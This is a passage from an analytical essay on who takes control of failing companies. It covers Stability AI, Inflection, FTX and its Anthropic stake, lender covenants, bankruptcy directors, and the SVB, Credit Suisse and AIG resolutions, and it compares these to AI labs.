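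As part of the deal, Stability's suppliers forgave about $100 million in existing debt and another $300 million in future obligations, according to The Information's reporting, as summarised by Complete Music Update (2024). The suppliers gave up claims worth five times what the new investors put in, yet none of the directors named in the coverage came from a supplier.

The suppliers had large claims but little power because their fallback was poor. Stability was losing $10 million a month and would have repaid very little in a liquidation. Switching off its servers would have destroyed its business and any chance of repayment. The $300 million was also a smaller loss than it sounds, since it was for computing that Stability had not yet used, and other AI companies were short of chips in 2024. The new investors owed Stability nothing, so they could set the terms, as Pistor's account predicts.

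In December 2024, Akkaraju told a conference that Stability AI had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing", Fortune (2024) reported. In an August 2026 press release about a new funding round, the company still presented Akkaraju and Parker as its leaders, more than two years after they took over.

### Inflection: Microsoft hires the company's staff

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, and no one has reported that it fell behind on its bills. But it had found no obvious way to earn the much larger sums it would need to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

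On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the startup's 70 employees. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported that Microsoft was paying Inflection $650 million. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reported that about $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still sell its technology to others. Inflection remained independent and turned from consumers to business customers.

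Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff in much the same way four months earlier. Buying Inflection would have required approval from its board and shareholders, and probably a long review by competition regulators. Employees can change jobs without anyone's permission, so Microsoft needed Inflection's agreement only for the licence and the waiver.

Inflection's investors had reason to accept the deal because they were getting their money back. Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection used the fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times their investment. The fee can't have been enough to pay every investor at that rate, since Inflection had raised twice the fee in its 2023 round alone.

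Reid Hoffman had interests on both sides of Microsoft's deal to hire Inflection's staff. He was a Microsoft director and, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, Inflection's third co-founder. He was also a partner at Greylock. Nobody has shown that he steered the deal.

Inflection's board kept all its formal authority, but the company had lost most of the people who made it valuable. The $30 million, less than 5% of the total, is a rough measure of what the board's right to object was worth to Microsoft. The true figure may be higher, because part of the licence fee may have been compensation for the lost staff. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring and the licence together counted as a merger, but cleared it.

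### Why a broken loan condition gives lenders a say

Stability's suppliers unintentionally became its lenders when it stopped paying them. A bank that chooses to lend to a company usually protects itself with covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave, such as keeping its debt below four times its annual profit or holding a minimum amount of cash. Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* explains that if the company breaks a covenant, the lender can demand the whole loan back at once, even if the company has made every payment on time.

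The lender seldom wants immediate repayment, because the company has usually spent the money and demanding it could force the company into bankruptcy, so the lender offers to waive the breach on conditions. It can ask the company to pay a fee, accept tighter spending limits, hire a turnaround adviser or, less formally, replace its chief executive. The board still makes these decisions, and the lender has no vote. In Nash's terms, however, the company's fallback has dropped from carrying on as before to possible bankruptcy, while a lender with good collateral has lost little.

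Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied the regulatory filings of all US non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, 10% to 20% of them reported breaking a financial covenant. Immediately after a breach, these companies spent less on acquisitions and equipment, paid less to shareholders, cut their debt sharply and replaced their chief executives more often. The changes in spending coincided with new, stricter loan terms. The new terms did not explain the changes of chief executive, so the researchers inferred that lenders also used informal influence.

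A company that breaks a covenant is usually doing badly, and its board might have dismissed the chief executive anyway, so the turnover finding is weaker evidence than the changes written into loan contracts. Lenders also seem to affect who sits on the board. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, a study designed to measure cause and effect, found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after a breach, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors. The effect was stronger at companies that kept their chief executive, which suggests that changing the board is partly a substitute for replacing the chief executive.

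A loan can also make a chief executive harder to dismiss. *Debt Contracting on Management* examines clauses that restrict changes of management, such as those that treat the chief executive's departure as a default. Lenders use them when they fear losing someone hard to replace, and the study found that chief executives were less than half as likely to leave while such a clause was in force. If a lab borrowed on these terms, the lender could call in the loan if the founder were dismissed, and directors would need to know that before voting on any dismissal.

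Defenders of creditor control argue that it removes managers whom shareholders have been too slow or too scattered to remove. Nini and colleagues found that profits and share prices improved after a breach, and concluded that creditors' actions raised the value of the average affected company. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (2026) cites other recent work in support, but also an older study that found breaches costly to shareholders, and evidence that companies cut investment and jobs. A lender gets back only its money plus interest, however well the borrower does, so it will tend to prefer caution. At an AI lab, that caution could slow a reckless race to build bigger models, but it could just as easily lead to the closure of research teams that bring in no revenue, including most safety teams.

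### FTX: sixty-eight hours to give up control

FTX had no lender of this kind. John Ray, the insolvency specialist who took it over, said in his *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that to his knowledge neither the main international exchange nor its American sister exchange had any long-term debt. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder, owned between 53% and 90% of the main company in each of the group's four parts, and many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting, so on paper he was very hard to remove.

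Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, gave the most detailed account of how it happened in his *Supplemental Declaration of Andrew G. Dietderich* (2023). At 8:44 a.m. on 8 November 2022, Can Sun, one of FTX's top lawyers, asked him to join a video call. Sun told him the international exchange could not cover what it owed its customers, and hired the firm to prepare for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it settles with its creditors.

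Dietderich suggested lining up someone to run a restructuring. His firm considered four candidates, found that two were unavailable, and sent FTX's lawyers the résumés of the other two. One was Ray, who had managed what was left of the energy company Enron after its collapse. Sun resigned that night.

On Thursday the Bahamian securities regulator froze the assets of FTX's subsidiary there. That afternoon Bankman-Fried spent about two hours on a video call with Dietderich. Bankman-Fried had his father, a law professor, in the room and three of his own lawyers on the line. There was no time to hold board meetings at more than 100 companies, so Dietderich drafted a single document that made Ray chief executive of all of them. It also gave Bankman-Fried's powers to Ray and let Ray decide whether to file for bankruptcy.

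Bankman-Fried's lawyers received the draft at 8:04 that evening. They first asked for a different chief executive, and FTX's remaining lawyers refused. At about 1 a.m. Dietderich learned that the group's Australian companies had gone into insolvency proceedings, and he feared that others would follow as offices opened around the world. Bankman-Fried's side then asked only that Stephen Neal, a senior lawyer at another firm, chair the board. FTX's lawyers agreed, provided Neal was ready to serve and had no conflict of interest. It was the middle of the night in California, where Neal lived, and Dietderich did not speak to him.

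Bankman-Fried's signature arrived at 4:24 a.m. on Friday, about 68 hours after Sun's first email. Ray authorised the bankruptcy, and the first filings went in at about 7:30. Late that morning Neal's firm announced that he could not serve. Bankman-Fried's lawyers proposed other directors, but Ray declined to discuss them. Bankman-Fried had signed before his one condition was settled, and by lunchtime he had no leverage left. OpenAI's directors would later get their conditions settled while the company still needed their consent.

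Bankman-Fried later said that Sullivan & Cromwell had put him under extreme pressure to file. Dietderich called this false. Dietderich's account is sworn and precise about times, though he wrote it to defend his firm's appointment to a lucrative case. It also describes plenty of pressure from others, including several FTX executives who contacted Bankman-Fried that night to urge him to sign. If he had not signed, he would have kept his majority stakes, but regulators and administrators were taking the companies from him one country at a time.

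#### The new board and its lawyers

Ray's powers included appointing directors, and within a week he had named five across the four parts of the group. Joseph Farnan, a former chief judge of the federal court in Delaware, led them. The others came from restructuring and finance. Ray said they would give FTX appropriate governance "for the first time".

Sullivan & Cromwell had put Ray forward, and he then asked the court to let the firm act as FTX's main bankruptcy lawyers. The firm had already handled 20 matters for the group, and FTX's senior American lawyer was one of its former partners. *Objection to Sullivan Cromwell as Lead Law Firm in FTX Bankruptcy* (Warren Winter, 2023) called the firm's earlier connections to FTX "legion". Dietderich replied that FTX had supplied less than 1% of the firm's revenue in 2022. The judge approved the appointment.

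The judge also refused to appoint an independent examiner, because one would be costly and would repeat work that Ray's team and others were doing. An appeals court overruled him in January 2024, after the government's bankruptcy watchdog argued that a disinterested person should investigate, as Fortune (2024) reported. The examiner, appointed after more than a year of litigation, found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell had known of the fraud, according to Protos' *We read the 230-page investigation into FTX so you don’t have to*.

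### Bankruptcy loans and bankruptcy directors

When a bank fails, a state authority usually takes it over. Other companies generally have to pay for their own bankruptcy, and many borrow to do it. This is called debtor-in-possession financing because the company, as debtor, keeps possession of its business. Few people would lend to a bankrupt company on ordinary terms, so the court can let the new lender be repaid before most or all existing creditors.

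The lender exerts control through the loan's conditions. The company typically has to follow an agreed budget, often week by week, and meet deadlines for selling itself or proposing a plan to creditors. The contract may also require it to employ a chief restructuring officer and treat dismissing that person as a default. A company that breaks the terms can lose its funding within days, so the directors can still vote but have little freedom to depart from those terms. At an AI lab, the budget would in practice determine how much compute went to safety testing.

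A company in bankruptcy may have new directors. *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel, 2022) uses hand-collected data to study experts who join a board shortly before or after a bankruptcy filing and often receive the board's power over the main decisions. They are typically former bankruptcy lawyers, investment bankers or distressed debt traders. According to conference materials from the American Bankruptcy Institute (2024), the share of Chapter 11 cases in which the board claimed to have independent directors rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019. Of 78 cases with bankruptcy directors, 71% had them judge restructuring proposals, negotiate with creditors or run a sale, and 44% had them investigate claims against the company's shareholders.

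Those investigations are the most contentious part. Suppose a company owes 100 to its unsecured creditors, those without collateral, and has 30 left to pay them. Its owner took out 20 the year before, perhaps improperly. If the creditors can sue and win, they share 50. If a new director settles the claim for 5, they share 35. Private equity firms and the law firms that advise them often choose these directors, so a director who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient.

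Ellias and colleagues found that unsecured creditors recovered on average 20% less when the company had a bankruptcy director. They acknowledge other possible explanations. A company whose owner has extracted a lot of money, for example, is more likely to want such a director and will also have less left for creditors, whoever sits on the board. The researchers say the finding shifts the burden of proof to the practice's defenders, which seems fair. *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2026) sets out the defenders' case that these directors bring expertise and help manage conflicts when an insider controls a failing company.

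FTX supports the defenders' case. Bankman-Fried signed Ray's appointment, yet Ray refused to deal with him and had Sullivan & Cromwell give prosecutors information before Bankman-Fried's arrest. Ray did not need Bankman-Fried for his next job. Sullivan & Cromwell, which had recommended Ray, was more likely to be useful to him again, so critics were right to examine that relationship too.

Directors also leave troubled boards on their own initiative. Marcel and Cowen (2014), in *Cleaning house or jumping ship?*, tested two explanations for why outside directors depart in unusual numbers after a financial fraud. Boards may push them out to restore the company's legitimacy and keep investors and suppliers from withdrawing, or directors may leave to protect their own reputations. Outsiders could confuse the two, since a company can describe either as a fresh start. If directors leave to protect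 their reputations, those with the most reason to go may include those best able to supervise a recovery.

No creditor owes any duty to a lab's safety mission. Lenders answer to their own investors, and a creditors' committee represents creditors. Ray gave Congress one "fundamental goal" in his *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022), "maximizing value for FTX's customers and creditors". That goal was right for a looted exchange, but at a bankrupt lab, where the trained models might be the most valuable asset, it would favour selling them to the highest bidder, unless a court, a regulator or an earlier contract ruled that bidder out.

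### How FTX's stake in Anthropic changed hands

When FTX collapsed, outsiders could not tell what would become of its shares in Anthropic. A contributor to *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the answer depended almost entirely on Anthropic's governing documents, which were not public.

By February 2024 the stake was 7.84% of Anthropic. Ray's team asked the bankruptcy judge for permission to sell it by auction or private deal, according to The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*. They sold it in two parts, both at about $30 a share.

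| Sale | Buyer | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC Third International Investment, Abu Dhabi | 16.6 million | $500 million |
| March 2024 | Jane Street, a trading firm | 3.3 million | $100 million |
| March 2024 | 22 others, including funds managed by Fidelity | 9.6 million | $284 million |
| Second sale | G Squared, a venture capital firm | 4.5 million | $135 million |
| Second sale | Other buyers | 10.5 million | $317 million |
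| Total | | 44.5 million | $1.34 billion |

The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* gives the figures for the first sale, and Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale* gives those for the second. The amounts for the unnamed buyers are calculated by subtraction.

FTX's Anthropic shares carried no votes, according to CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024). Its sources also said that Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge buyers. The founders took no part in the talks but told the bankers they would not accept Saudi money, and executives cited national security. The founders did not plan to object to other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, whose group includes ATIC.

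These terms protected Anthropic because they were in place before FTX failed. The founders did not have to find $1.3 billion to keep the shares from an unwelcome buyer, or persuade a judge to weigh a lab's mission against a higher bid. If the shares had carried ordinary votes, a bankruptcy that had nothing to do with Anthropic could have given an Abu Dhabi state fund nearly 3% of the vote. That is far from control, but founders might need such a holder's support in a close vote.

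Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that the buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares stood to gain about $35 billion between them. FTX's customers got none of that gain, because Ray's team had sold the shares in 2024 to repay them.

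## Bank failures: Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse and AIG

FTX's lawyers needed 68 hours and the founder's signature to put someone else in charge. A US banking regulator can take over a bank in a morning without the consent of its owners or managers, because Congress decided in advance who takes control when a bank fails. This legal process, called resolution, exists because a run can destroy a bank within days and spread to others.

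Officials have routinely followed the process at hundreds of small banks, but in the largest failures they have been much more willing to change the rules about who bears the losses or to improvise a different solution.

### How US authorities take over a failing bank

1. The authority that licensed the bank, which may be a state or a federal regulator, closes it. Regulators prefer to do this on a Friday evening, which leaves a weekend to sort things out.
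2. The regulator appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC is the government agency that insures deposits, up to $250,000 for each depositor at a bank. As receiver it immediately acquires all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers.
3. The FDIC removes the senior managers and keeps most of the other staff for a while.
4. If a buyer is ready, the FDIC sells it the deposits and some or all of the loans, and the branches reopen on Monday under a new owner. Otherwise the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank under its control that keeps accounts and payments working until it finds a buyer.
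5. The FDIC sells whatever is left and pays creditors in a fixed legal order. Depositors come before other creditors, and shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. This usually means depositors with more than $250,000 lose some of the excess. The bank's owners can sue for money later, but courts generally can't stop the FDIC while it is handling the failure. The FDIC dealt with 465 failed banks this way between 2008 and 2012, most of them small.

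### Silicon Valley Bank: a run that took a day

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States and served technology start-ups and their investors. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Venture capital firms then began telling their start-ups to move their money.

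Silicon Valley Bank's customers had withdrawn $42 billion by the end of Thursday, according to an ABC News report in My Central Oregon's *Silicon Valley Bank collapse*. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, lost about $17 billion over ten days in 2008. The Federal Reserve partly blamed social media for the speed of the withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank, according to PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later told the Senate that Silicon Valley Bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Withdrawals over the two days would have totaled more than four-fifths of its deposits.

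California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday morning because it could not wait until evening, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. At first the FDIC followed the normal rule. It promised insured depositors their money by Monday, and offered uninsured depositors a partial payment within a week and a certificate for the rest. Thousands of start-ups did not know whether they could pay their staff.

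The FDIC looked for a buyer over the weekend but received no acceptable bid. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that every SVB depositor would have access to all their money the next morning. They did the same for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day.

The law allowed this. WilmerHale's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors* (2023) explains that the "systemic risk exception" lets the FDIC protect uninsured depositors if winding up a bank in the ordinary way would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must vote for it. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor adds that the Treasury secretary must agree, in consultation with the president. Congress evidently foresaw that officials would want to break the least-cost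 rule in an emergency, and decided in advance whose agreement they would need.

The officials argued that if SVB's customers took losses, companies elsewhere would empty their own uninsured accounts on Monday. In their joint statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), they promised that taxpayers would bear none of the cost. The FDIC later charged other banks, mostly large ones, about $16 billion for protecting the uninsured depositors of SVB and Signature. The officials' fear of withdrawals elsewhere gained some support when customers kept pulling money out of First Republic, another Californian bank, until it failed on 1 May.

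Critics objected that the rescue rewarded companies that had left millions in one account without checking the bank, and that large depositors would expect the same treatment next time. Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, told senators that week that uninsured depositors at other banks would be protected only if officials judged the danger serious enough. Her statement described the law accurately, but it gave companies with large balances at small banks a good reason to move to big ones. The Federal Reserve (2023) limited its review of the failure to events up to 8 March, so it did not assess the weekend decision.

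Control of SVB passed as the law provided, despite the argument over who should bear the losses. The FDIC removed the bank's senior managers and let its shareholders lose everything. Sidley's *Federal Banking Regulators Announce Full Deposit Insurance Coverage of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) records that the FDIC then moved the deposits to a bridge bank and chose Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as its chief executive. On 26 March the FDIC agreed to sell the bridge bank's deposits and loans to First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, which still ran the business a year later.

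### Credit Suisse: a tested plan that the government set aside

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a much more detailed plan for its failure than SVB did. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) notes that the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning only months before its rescue. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, gave those marks and would also have carried out the resolution.

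The best account of what followed is the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion from Credit Suisse in the autumn of 2022. In mid-October FINMA began drafting an order to restructure the bank, and in early November it successfully tested the emergency plan on live data with help from American and British regulators.

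Officials were also pursuing a sale. At a conference in Washington in October, the chairman of the Swiss National Bank, the central bank, sounded out the chairman of UBS, Credit Suisse's larger rival. In late December FINMA told Credit Suisse to prepare for a sale, including an emergency takeover by UBS.

Meanwhile, Credit Suisse and the Swiss authorities avoided steps that might look like an admission of trouble. Credit Suisse decided three times against borrowing emergency money from the central bank, partly because it would have had to disclose the loan. In November the government dropped a plan for state-guaranteed loans, partly because Credit Suisse feared the public reaction. In December the finance minister and the central bank's chairman publicly backed Credit Suisse's strategy, although the authorities had begun to doubt it would work.

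#### The weekend of the sale

On 15 March 2023, five days after the closure of SVB, the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, said that it would not invest any more. Swiss officials met at noon and gave themselves until Sunday evening, before Asian markets opened, to find a solution. At 4 p.m. the chairman of UBS handed them a one-page list of conditions, which included a state guarantee against losses and mentioned writing off some of Credit Suisse's bonds. The officials told UBS that they could not meet some of its demands and could meet others only in part.

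Under Swiss law, the shareholders of both banks would normally have voted on a merger, which takes weeks. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, used its constitutional emergency powers to remove the vote. A first emergency decree, on state-backed loans, took effect on Thursday evening, but the government did not publish it until Sunday. By then it had amended the decree to let the banks merge without their shareholders' approval.

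UBS paid about CHF 3 billion in its own shares, less than half of Credit Suisse's stock market value on Friday. UBS had first offered about $1 billion, according to the Financial Times. The government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses if UBS lost more than CHF 5 billion on certain assets, and it guaranteed CHF 100 billion of central bank loans. A small parliamentary committee approved the guarantees over the weekend. In April the lower house voted against them, but the vote had no legal effect. UBS completed the takeover on 12 June and had sole control from then on.

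Credit Suisse's board still had to sign, as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023, and its reluctance may have helped raise the price. But the alternative was a resolution in which the shareholders would have lost everything. UBS, by contrast, was the kind of rescuer Pistor describes, with no duty to help.

#### Why not use the plan?

If the sale had fallen through that Sunday, FINMA would have carried out the restructuring plan, according to PwC's *FSB-Bericht zum Ausfall von Banken im Jahr 2023*, which summarizes a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. FINMA would have cancelled Credit Suisse's shares and converted many of its bonds into new shares, making the bondholders its owners. FINMA preferred the sale because markets were already nervous after the American failures. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that carrying out the plan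 would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

The plan was meant to restore Credit Suisse's capital, but the bank had lost its customers' trust. The central bank had similarly argued in December that extra loans could not cure a chronic loss of trust. Under the plan, Credit Suisse would have opened on Monday with more capital but the same name, and customers might have kept leaving, whereas UBS brought a name they still trusted.

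The critics have a strong case too. finews.asia's *FSB* reports that the Financial Stability Board concluded Switzerland could have resolved Credit Suisse under the existing international rules, though it defended the choice of a sale. If officials won't use a plan they have just tested successfully, it is hard to believe they will ever use one at a large bank. The sale also left Switzerland with a single, much bigger global bank and no domestic rival able to buy it. FINMA later suspended its approval of UBS's emergency plans until UBS had adapted them, according to FX News Group's *UBS’s recovery and emergency plans to be revised*.

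The parliamentary committee largely sided with the government. It unanimously found the use of emergency powers lawful, according to finews.asia's *CS-PUK Criticizes Lack of Early Crisis Detection*. It blamed the crisis on the bank's management and credited the authorities with preventing a global one, but criticised the government for delaying a law on state-backed loans, which other financial centres already had. According to passages quoted by niepelt.ch, the emergency planning also focused too heavily on Switzerland for a bank that operated worldwide.

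#### The bonds written down to zero

As part of the sale, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. AT1 bonds pay high interest because investors can lose everything if the bank gets into serious trouble. Shareholders normally take losses first, but here they received CHF 3 billion while the bondholders got nothing. UBS benefited most, because the bank it was buying now owed that much less to bondholders. The next day, European regulators publicly assured investors that in their countries shareholders would bear losses before AT1 holders.

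About 3,000 investors appealed. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in a lead case (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The contracts allowed a write-off after a "viability event". FINMA and UBS argued that one had occurred, but the court disagreed because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state had supplied cash, not capital. The court also found that no law gave FINMA the power to order the write-off. The government had added a clause to its emergency decree that day to provide this power, but the court held that the clause was unconstitutional. According to DLA Piper (2025), the court also rejected FINMA's argument that the order was an act of state security that courts could not review.

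The ruling cancelled the order but left open whether the bondholders get their money back. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the appeal was still pending in late October 2026. Two other decisions by the Supreme Court suggest that it may be more sympathetic to the government. In October 2025 it rejected a claim by a shareholder whose 12,000 Credit Suisse shares had become 533 UBS shares (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). Its written reasons, published in September 2026, accepted that the conditions for emergency law had been met, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026).

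In October 2026 the Supreme Court also upheld the cancellation of senior Credit Suisse managers' bonuses. It overturned a decision by the same lower court that had ruled for the bondholders, and criticised that court for reading the law too narrowly (Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026)). But taking away a bonus from the manager of a rescued bank is easier to justify than cancelling an outside investor's bond, so FINMA could still lose the bondholder case. Whichever way the court decides, UBS will keep Credit Suisse and the bondholders can win only money.

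### AIG: a loan in return for four-fifths of the company

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had no resolution regime when it ran out of cash in September 2008. State regulators supervised its insurance subsidiaries, but no authority could take over the parent company, which had guaranteed one unit's huge bets on mortgage securities. Outside bankruptcy, only shareholders could replace the parent's directors.

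The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The same day, rating agencies downgraded AIG, which obliged it to hand over billions of dollars in collateral that it did not have. Private banks considered a rescue and declined. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve offered to lend up to $85 billion for two years at a very high interest rate. In return it demanded a 79.9% stake in AIG for the US government, which avoided the awkward accounting consequences of a stake of 80% or more.

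AIG's directors had a few hours to decide whether to accept the government's terms. They could legally refuse, but the alternative was bankruptcy, so they accepted. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had already told Robert Willumstad, who had been chief executive for only three months, that he would be replaced. Edward Liddy, a former head of the insurer Allstate, took over that week. AIG issued the government's stake as a new class of voting shares without asking its existing shareholders. A year later, a trust acting for the Treasury held nearly four-fifths of the votes, and Robert Benmosche had replaced Liddy as chief executive.

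Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011 for at least $25 billion. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had the right to lend to AIG but not to demand ownership of it in return. But he awarded Starr no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

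In 2017, an appeals court threw out the ruling on ownership, holding that any claim belonged to AIG, not to Starr. AIG's board had decided not to sue, and most of the directors who made that decision had joined while the government controlled the votes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so it remains unsettled whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully take the stake.

The officials argued that if AIG had collapsed a day after Lehman, it could have brought down banks around the world. The government took a large stake to compensate taxpayers for the risk and to discourage other companies from counting on a rescue. It eventually sold its shares and, by its own count, made about $23 billion on the rescue.

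Critics complained that the Federal Reserve lent to big banks that autumn without taking them over, and that it let AIG's trading partners, including Goldman Sachs, collect in full on many of their contracts. Both complaints are fair. Officials who improvise a rescue in an evening have no rule to follow, so they can treat one company far more harshly than another in similar trouble.

In 2010 Congress gave the FDIC power to resolve large financial companies that are not banks. It also limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to programmes open to many borrowers, so the Fed could no longer design a loan for one company.

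### Three promises made in calm times

#### Living wills

After 2008, large banks had to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how an authority could break up or restructure the bank without a public rescue. Credit Suisse had one that FINMA considered excellent, and the government chose not to use it. SVB filed its first in December 2022, three months before it failed. The plan was of little use because the run left no time to arrange an orderly sale.

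Living wills have been more useful for preparing authorities for a crisis than for showing what they will do in one. Urban Angehrn, FINMA's chief executive at the time, told Swissinfo that the plans gave the authorities options that had not existed ten years earlier. The parliamentary committee agreed that the November exercise had helped to make restructuring a realistic alternative. Without that alternative, officials would have been in an even weaker position in the talks with UBS. But the plan was a poor guide to who would lose money.

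#### Compulsory early intervention

Since 1991, US law has required supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Capital is what would remain for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank that falls below the first threshold must limit its growth and submit a recovery plan. If its capital falls further, supervisors can make it replace its directors or managers. Once its capital falls to 2% of its assets, they have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else. Congress wanted to stop supervisors from waiting in the hope that banks would recover, as they had in the 1980s when hundreds of savings banks were failing.

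SVB never triggered the rule, because on paper it had ample capital until the week it failed. The figures left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it intended to hold until they matured, enough to use up nearly all of its capital. The US Government Accountability Office had warned about this weakness in the rule in 2011. It found that every bank that had gone through the process since 2008 and then failed had still cost the insurance fund money, since capital usually falls only after other signs of trouble have appeared.

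Supervisors could have acted on those other signs. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its staff had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities and had done too little to get the bank to fix the ones they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed. Supervisors need judgement to act on a warning, and they have to defend that judgement against a bank that can point to years of profits. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors weigh future risks as well as current financial figures.

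Swiss law left more to the regulator's discretion, and FINMA used that discretion to make Credit Suisse look stronger. In 2017 it granted the parent bank a "regulatory filter", which let the bank count as capital part of its subsidiaries' value that new accounting rules would have excluded. FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but it came to CHF 15.3 billion. According to the parliamentary committee, without the filter the parent bank's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% to 5% in under three years, leaving it well below the legal minimum by late 2022. Because of the filter, FINMA did not have to demand new capital while the bank might still have been able to raise it easily.

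FINMA said that Credit Suisse had insisted on the filter before agreeing to other changes to the capital rules. The committee found no evidence of this and judged the filter lawful but inappropriate. In both countries, early intervention had failed well before the acute crisis, because officials had weakened it or relied on the wrong figures.

#### Debt that absorbs losses

Under the third promise, known as bail-in, some of a bank's bondholders agree in advance to lose their money or become its owners if it fails. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 80, bail-in bonds of 12 and capital of 8, and then loses 10.

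| | Before the loss | After the loss | After bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Capital | 8 | −2 | 10 |

In a bail-in, the old shareholders lose everything, the bondholders exchange a claim of 12 for a bank worth 10, and depositors lose nothing. Bail-in therefore determines both who pays for the failure and who owns the bank afterward, and the bank doesn't have to find a new investor over a weekend.

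European regulators carried this out at Spain's Banco Popular in June 2017. When the bank ran short of cash, they wiped out its shareholders and AT1 holders overnight, converted another class of bonds into shares, and sold those shares to the bank Santander for one euro. They had a willing buyer, and Popular did most of its business in Spain and Portugal.

At Credit Suisse, officials enforced the losses on the AT1 holders while sparing the shareholders and the holders of other bail-in bonds. They defended this by saying the package had to be acceptable to UBS and ready by Sunday night. But AT1 buyers now know that officials may change the order in which investors lose money, and that a court may take years to decide whether the officials were entitled to do so. SVB offers little evidence either way, because US rules did not require a bank of its size to issue bail-in debt.

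### Why a lab is harder to take over than a bank

No AI lab has a deposit insurer. The FDIC could promise SVB's customers that they would be paid on Monday because banks had paid into its insurance fund for decades. If a lab could not pay for next week's compute, an official would first have to find the money, probably by negotiating with the lab's suppliers and investors.

A lab has no receiver either. Bankruptcy comes closest, but the company's own board usually starts it, and its aim is to pay creditors. A bank's supervisors also have staff who know its books, while an agency sent into a lab at short notice might not know which computers held the most important model. It is also not obvious when the agency should step in. Regulators agree that a bank fails when it runs out of capital or cash, although SVB shows how badly they can measure this. A lab could still be highly profitable when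 its board lost control of the chief executive, or its staff lost control of a model.

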